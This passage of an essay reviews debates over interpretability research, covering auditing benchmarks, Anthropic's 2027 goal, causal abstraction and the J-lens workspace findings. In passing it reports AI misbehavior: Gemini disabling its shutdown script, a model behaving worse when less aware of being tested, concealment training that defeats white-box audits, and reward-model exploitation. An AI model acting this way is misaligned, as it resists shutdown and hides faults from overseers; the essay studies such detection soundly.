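He concluded that researchers should look for problems where a little insight helps a lot, rather than give up. SHIFT was an attempt to find such a problem. But a critic can use the same claim to argue that if crude tools don't help after many years, better ones probably won't either.

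Whether the claim is true depends on the task. Suppose a tool lets an auditor examine a tenth of a model's mechanisms, and any fault is equally likely to be in each of them. The auditor should then find about a tenth of such faults, so crude tools should already have some value for this task.

Showing that a model has no fault is different. If the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a fault and the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

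(1 − f) / (2 − f).

| Share of the model examined | Chance that a fault remains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Examining a tenth of the model provides almost no reassurance, and an auditor who needs the chance of missing a fault to be around 1% has to examine nearly all of it. The problem might be worse with a deceptive model if its faults tend to be in the parts that are hardest to understand.

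The lack of useful tools today is therefore real evidence against using interpretability to find faults, but weak evidence against using it to rule them out. The record on finding faults is mixed. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped agents uncover a hidden objective in some of their audits, and steering helped show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested. Neither result required a near-complete account of the model. These successes favor crude interpretability, but they give little support to the idea that researchers must finish reverse-engineering a network before getting useful results.

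### A decade of disappointing returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think interpretability's record is already long enough to judge. They call its returns "roughly nonexistent" and go through the methods one at a time, including feature synthesis, saliency maps and SAEs. They also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for a task, but these explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

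Their list leaves out induction heads, which influenced the design of new networks, and it appeared before NLAs and the audit of Sonnet 4.5. But it would be hard to draw up an equally long list of methods that have become standard tools for engineers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also offer a reason to expect failure. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may have to fit into a paragraph. They argue that such a summary must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a short summary left nothing out, the huge model would have been unnecessary. This is a good argument against summarizing a whole model, but an auditor who wants to know why a model deleted a particular file doesn't need a summary of the whole model.

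Both sides appeal to biology. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that nobody tries to explain living things by starting from subatomic particles. Potts replies that biologists aren't discouraged by systems much harder to study than a neural network, which people built and can rerun exactly. Biologists made a lot of progress by studying genes and molecules, which are between electrons and animals in size. The analogy suggests that choosing the right level of study matters, but it doesn't show which parts of a network correspond to genes.

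Hendrycks and Hiscott would start at a higher level, with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop it, and he and Hiscott report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. It should face the same comparisons as other methods. In AuditBench, the auditing agent did worse when models were steered toward honesty, a method of the same general kind, than it did with chat alone.

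### If the ordinary methods get worse

A white-box tool could also become competitive without improving if the methods it competes with stop working. In 2023, Segerie expected that advanced models would have to write out their reasoning to make elaborate plans, and that reading it would be much easier than examining activations. Reading the reasoning worked well when DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini disabled its shutdown script. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. One company's report on one model doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that an easy and successful method can become less effective.

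Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams attacking the model from outside, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail. This seems like the most persuasive reason to fund interpretability tools that other methods currently outperform.

It assumes, though, that the tools will hold up better than the tests, which wasn't always true in AuditBench. On models that had learned their behavior from documents, stronger concealment training made the white-box tools a hindrance instead of a help but hardly affected the best black-box tool. Researchers would need to repeat such comparisons on models that hide things without being specially trained to.

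Some of Gao's readers think the danger goes further, because developers who use a signal from inside a model to train it may teach the model to hide that signal. One reader expects complete understanding to withstand this better, because developers could find the cause of a problem and correct that instead of training against a symptom. Nobody can test this yet, since nobody completely understands any capable model.

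A falling black-box baseline would also be bad news, even if it made white-box tools the better choice. Suppose the best black-box method finds 58% of hidden behaviors today and a white-box tool finds 38%. If the black-box figure drops to 30% on the next generation of models and the white-box figure stays at 38%, the best available audit will miss 62% of the behaviors instead of 42%.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

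In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

No published result as of October 2026 comes close to meeting Anthropic's target. Agents with an NLA and no training data missed Anthropic's planted objective in most of their audits, and the white-box tools in AuditBench added almost nothing on average. These tests involve planted behaviors and fairly small auditing models, so they don't measure the goal directly, and Anthropic may have better tools than it has described. Still, "reliably" and "most" must mean finding more than half of the problems with few false alarms. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if "by 2027" means the start of that year, and has a little over a year left if it means the end.

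Missing it wouldn't refute Amodei's longer-term prediction. He said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also described the situation as a race, and thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. If they do, a tool that arrives in 2033 could be years too late.

An NLA learns to describe activations without anyone working out the network's circuits. If Anthropic succeeds with NLAs, that would show that looking inside models is useful, but not that the slow basic research of explaining them piece by piece was necessary.

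### Telling slow progress from none

Checking only whether a tool beats a baseline can hide its progress. Suppose the best ordinary method finds half of the faults in a fixed set of models. One tool finds 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% of them in four successive years, and another finds 5%, 6%, 4% and 5%. Both lose every year, but only the first is on course to win soon. Anyone who claims a tool needs more time should therefore publish its success rate on the same test each year, along with the best baseline's rate.

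Tests of understanding can instead be too strict. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of. When every score is zero, researchers can't tell whether the field is halfway to its goal or getting nowhere, so he recommends starting with weaker measures and gradually making them stricter. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones that a written explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. He also notes that few people want to publish a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one, even if it passed a harder test.

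Tests on randomly chosen parts of a model are especially informative because nobody can improve the result by picking easy examples. One commenter on Segerie's post said he would consider the field much closer to success if its explanations worked reasonably well on random parts of a model, even if they took a lot of labor to produce. The figures from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim are a start. It will be progress if the share for sparse models rises well above 15% under the same test, or if the same thing happens in larger models. A rise that comes only from using a better language model to write the rules may still be useful, but we would learn less from it about sparse training.

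Sparse models now need at least 100 times as much computing power as dense ones. Gao's plan would become more plausible if that ratio fell steadily, or if researchers built an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1. But the leading models are improving too, so researchers could make real progress and still fall further behind if they take eight years to understand a model from 2018 while companies build much larger ones.

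Researchers could say in advance what would change their minds. In 2023, Segerie asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. A plan with dates would make it much harder to mistake a stalled project for one that needs more time.

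## Understanding valued for its own sake

Ngo and Gao both defend basic research as a route to something useful, so critics can ask them what the benefit will be and when it will come. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, thinks some of the field's questions deserve answers even if nobody ever uses them. He gave his reasons in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, where workshop organizers had asked for his opinion of the DeepMind team's pragmatic vision, and published the talk as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025).

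### Bau's three views of the field

Bau sorts his lab's questions into three groups. On the adversarial view, a model's output may differ from what it represents internally, so researchers try to build something like a lie detector. One of his examples is Anthropic's game of finding a hidden objective. On the empowerment view, the worry is that people will stop understanding the world as AI gets better at thinking for them, and interpretability can help by teaching them what models have learned. His example is the study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. On the scientific view, researchers study models to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are. Humans used to be the only clear example of rational thought, but models are now a second example that researchers can take apart.

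Of the three views Bau discusses, only the scientific one values understanding without requiring a practical benefit. A lie detector is a tool, so the usefulness test applies to it directly. Empowerment involves teaching people, which is also a benefit, and researchers can measure whether they learn. Bau calls empowerment the most important of the three, but he says that people should pursue the scientific questions "even if there is no practical reason" to answer them.

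### Galileo's telescope

Like Ngo, Bau appeals to Galileo, but in more detail. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had gone from making fine artistic glass to making lenses for spectacles. In 1608, the Dutch spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on an instrument for seeing distant things as if they were nearby. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own, and increased the magnification from 3 to 20 times. From a bell tower, he showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no military use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

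Galileo's story supports practical research more than Bau seems to intend. Lenses were available because people wanted spectacles, and Galileo got his raise because the telescope promised to be useful in war. By then, looking at Jupiter took little extra effort. Interpretability researchers with a scientific question often have to build their tools as well, and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a leading model takes a lot of compute. The story is therefore a good argument for letting people use working tools on questions nobody has asked them to answer, but a much weaker one for spending years on a tool that has no use beyond satisfying curiosity.

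One reader, Davi, objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious. He had long been thinking about the great scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to add context about Copernicus, who had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun.

The dispute mattered because it included claims that the observations could test. If everything in the heavens circled the Earth, nothing would circle Jupiter. Jupiter's moons refuted that idea, but they didn't prove Copernicus right, because they also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. "What does it mean to think?" can't be tested in this way until someone turns it into rival claims that an experiment could tell apart.

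Bau's examples of scientific work include research by Todd and colleagues on how models come to represent functions (operations a model can apply, rather than things it can name) and the study behind ROME, the fact-editing method. The ROME study shows one way in which understanding is a stricter standard than usefulness. When Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly mattered, ROME remained just as useful, but the study's account of where models store facts lost important evidence.

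### Geiger on what counts as an explanation

Atticus Geiger, who develops causal methods for interpretability, tries to make that standard precise. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, he distinguishes predicting, controlling and understanding models. His views on the first two are much like Casper's. He would use a probe to detect a known concept, and he thinks steering has to compete with prompting and fine-tuning. He hadn't yet seen a setting where steering was clearly the right choice. But he considers the core of mechanistic interpretability to be finding out which algorithm a network carries out, rather than prediction or control.

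His approach, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm and a claim about where each of its variables is stored in the network's activations. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = x + y and then s + z. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, s is 3 and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, s is 9. The researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold s in the second run and puts them into the first. The network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. If it doesn't, the proposal is wrong about the algorithm or the location of s.

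One success proves little, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Geiger and his collaborators also developed a method that searches for the directions in which such swaps work, without changing the network's weights. The ROME results are a reason for caution, because a search can find interventions that work in places the model doesn't normally use. A convincing study would therefore test new inputs and show that the same search fails for a wrong algorithm.

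Geiger wants researchers to register their criteria for success in advance and to admit when they don't meet them. He admires Redwood Research for doing roughly this. Redwood tested its explanations, concluded that interpretability was really hard, and stopped considering it a viable approach. His strongest complaint about SAEs is also scientific. They learn only from the activations that occur when a model runs normally, which he compares to doing science without experiments.

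### A workspace inside a language model

The most ambitious recent finding of the scientific kind appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain contains many specialized processes that work separately, and that a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The researchers asked whether language models have a similar workspace, made up of a small set of representations that a model can put into words, call up on instruction, reason with and apply to many tasks, while most of its processing goes on without them.

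They searched for such representations with a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Let h be an activation at some layer and h′ the final layer's activation at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative ∂h′/∂h describes how a tiny change to h would change h′. The researchers averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts to get one table J for each layer. To read an activation, they compute

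softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging is supposed to separate this general disposition from what the model happens to be doing in one text. The researchers call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space.

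In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, but it seemed to have an outsized role in reasoning. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. Researchers also had the model read a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but when it continued the text, it kept writing in Spanish. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

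Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that models have everything the theory ascribes to the brain. A language model has no obviously separate processing modules, and nothing in a single pass through the network corresponds to the brain's feedback loops. They also take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. In the resulting collection (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026), Neel Nanda separates four claims. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives access to some of it. He is somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He considers the fourth claim, that this memory resembles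 a global workspace, the least interesting and has no strong opinion on it.

### Duller explanations

A scientific claim is weak if a less exciting explanation would produce the same results, so Nanda looked for such explanations. For example, if replacing "France" in the J-space changes the model's answer to "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model may have worked out France first and Paris second. Or it may have just combined a general sense of Frenchness with a request for a capital, so that changing "France" amounts to changing "Paris". If so, swapping "Paris" directly should work about as well at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5's workspace layers, swapping the country worked considerably better, which is good evidence for two steps.

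Another possibility is that some of the J-space's properties come from the J-lens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what the averaging selects. For a direction v, the strength of the lens's response is

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ₁ × ρ₂,

where a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer, ρ₁ is the share of this effect that survives averaging over later positions, and ρ₂ is the share that survives averaging over texts. With invented figures, a direction with an effect of 2 and shares of 0.9 and 0.9 gets 1.62. A direction with an effect of 5 gets only 0.5 if its shares are 0.5 and 0.2, because its effects in different places mostly cancel out.

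The lens favors directions that have lasting effects and work the same way everywhere. This makes some of the evidence for a workspace less surprising. For example, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) summarizes a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the network's feed-forward layers amplify J-space directions far more than random ones. A method that selects directions with large effects on the final layer should beat random directions on that test. A harder comparison would use other directions with equally large effects. Ostrow and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the J-space is a global workspace.

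Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, is more hostile in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. He argues that the lens selects whatever a model is disposed to say, and that information a model can report will naturally also be available for reasoning. If so, a theory of consciousness built on the J-space could hardly fail its tests.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer consciousness from the J-space, but one experiment is evidence against the view that the J-space only reflects what the model is about to say. Claude read a passage about croissants and the Louvre that never mentioned France. The researchers asked it to name either the implied country or a different one, and removed "France" from the J-space in the early workspace layers. The model then failed to avoid France about five times as often, while its ability to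 name the country hardly changed. If the direction only reflected that the model was about to say "France", removing it should have made France easier to avoid. Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested this kind of test, conclude that the model needs the early representation to suppress the obvious answer.

### Repeating the experiments on other models

A finding about language models in general should hold for more than one company's models. The J-lens is unusually easy to check because it needs little data. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built one for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 short texts.

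Nanda's team got mixed results. The lens could read and change concepts across languages and identify the intended words behind typos. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on the model's reports, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. On questions like the one about champagne, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the less interesting explanation may be right for Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that the other failures came from his team's mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. This is plausible, but similar explanations could be offered for any failed replication. Testing harder questions that Qwen can still answer would help settle the matter.

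The layers of Sonnet 4.5 fell into three sharp blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Nanda found four or five bands in Qwen, with less clear boundaries. Hoel cites someone else's analysis of many open models, which also showed no sharp division into three, though it wasn't an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that the transition is more gradual in some models. So the three blocks may be specific to Sonnet 4.5, even if other models also keep intermediate results in their middle layers.

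Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested models that run the same layers several times. They found signs of a workspace in both looped models, but one, Huginn, lacked an important property. Huginn put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but never did so in 97 attempts with concepts the researchers had inserted. Two other results disappeared when Wang and Reid replaced a simple way of reading the lens with the more elaborate one from the original study. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check that a result doesn't depend on how they read the lens.

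### An experiment that could refute the workspace

The theory requires other processes to use what the workspace contains. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, point out that removing a channel and observing that the network fails can't establish this. Suppose one module stores who holds the football and another stores where everyone is. When the network is asked where the football is, the second module might receive the holder's name and look up the location, or it might receive the finished answer and pass it on. Removing the channel would make the network fail in either case.

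In their test, the researchers replace the first module's message in one story with its message from a second story, chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer. In the first story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
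| Passes on a finished answer | Kitchen |
| Combines the name "Bill" with its own knowledge | Hospital |

He and Wu first tried this on small networks built to work in a known way, and the test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to a small language model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. The model answered "hospital" or its equivalent in 97% of cases after the swap, compared with 0.4% without it. Two of the other models they trained differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. Accuracy and ablation couldn't distinguish the two.

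Gurnee and colleagues' finding still needs this kind of test, though it will be harder to run on a large model, where information can take many routes. Dehaene and Naccache propose other tests, such as showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. Based on research on the brain, they would expect the J-space to switch on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

### Whom the usefulness test binds

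The workspace paper also makes practical claims, which have to meet a different standard. For example, the J-lens revealed words like "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the errors of reward models. Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the lens did somewhat better than an SAE and about as well as a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in some settings, but much worse at identifying reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. He considers the evaluation noisy because its right answers depended partly on NLAs. Poor results in audits wouldn't rule out a workspace in models, and the lens could be a good auditing tool even if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

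Casper assumes that safety is the main justification for interpretability research, so the argument doesn't apply to a scientist who claims no safety benefit. But that scientist also gives up any claim to safety funding, and has to compete for money with neuroscientists, linguists and everyone else who studies something interesting. Interpretability should compete fairly well, because few other scientists can exactly rerun the system they study and change any part of it.

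The two sides compete for the same money and researchers. A safety funder who pays for research on the nature of meaning has less to spend on finding faults, and a talented researcher can't work full-time on both. Bau accepts that practical work is urgent and asks only that his colleagues "take a moment" to look at the stars. Casper also considers exploratory work necessary, provided that researchers label it as such. The two sides still disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to curiosity, and Bau doesn't suggest a figure.

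### The dispute over safety washing

The conflict becomes sharper when someone funds or promotes research as safety work and then defends it as basic science. Casper suspected Anthropic of roughly this in May 2024, after its paper on SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he praised the paper's experiments but wondered whether "safety washing" explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work. He complained that Anthropic made sweeping claims, didn't submit its work to peer review, and promoted each paper heavily without comparing its methods with baselines. He also thought this publicity had consequences, because a policy memo had apparently dismissed safety concerns on the grounds that researchers had solved interpretability.

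Other researchers thought he was blaming the wrong people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic had never said anything close to this, and that Chris Olah, who led its interpretability research, had just told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Nanda said the firm was lying to governments rather than repeating Anthropic's hype. Another reader reported that two people associated with the firm's letter had admitted the claim was false.

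Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought that statements like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with part of the complaint. He thought people systematically overrated the team's work and that the team could do more to prevent this, which matters because researchers in the field hope to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

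The replies dealt well with the memo but not with the missing baselines, which were Casper's better evidence. Missing baselines are still weak evidence about motives, since scientists who sincerely care about safety also leave them out. Anthropic's later behavior counts somewhat against the suspicion. In its 2025 auditing game, it reported that ordinary semantic search had found the incriminating documents as easily as its SAE had, a result that a company concerned only with appearances could have left out.

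Hoel has a similar suspicion about the workspace paper, because he thinks a company benefits when customers believe its product might be conscious. Anthropic's public announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), does open by comparing the research with the reader's own conscious thoughts. But outsiders can judge this finding without settling the company's motives, because the J-lens works on open models. Nanda's team could report which experiments had failed on Qwen. In 2024, by contrast, only Anthropic could train an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet.
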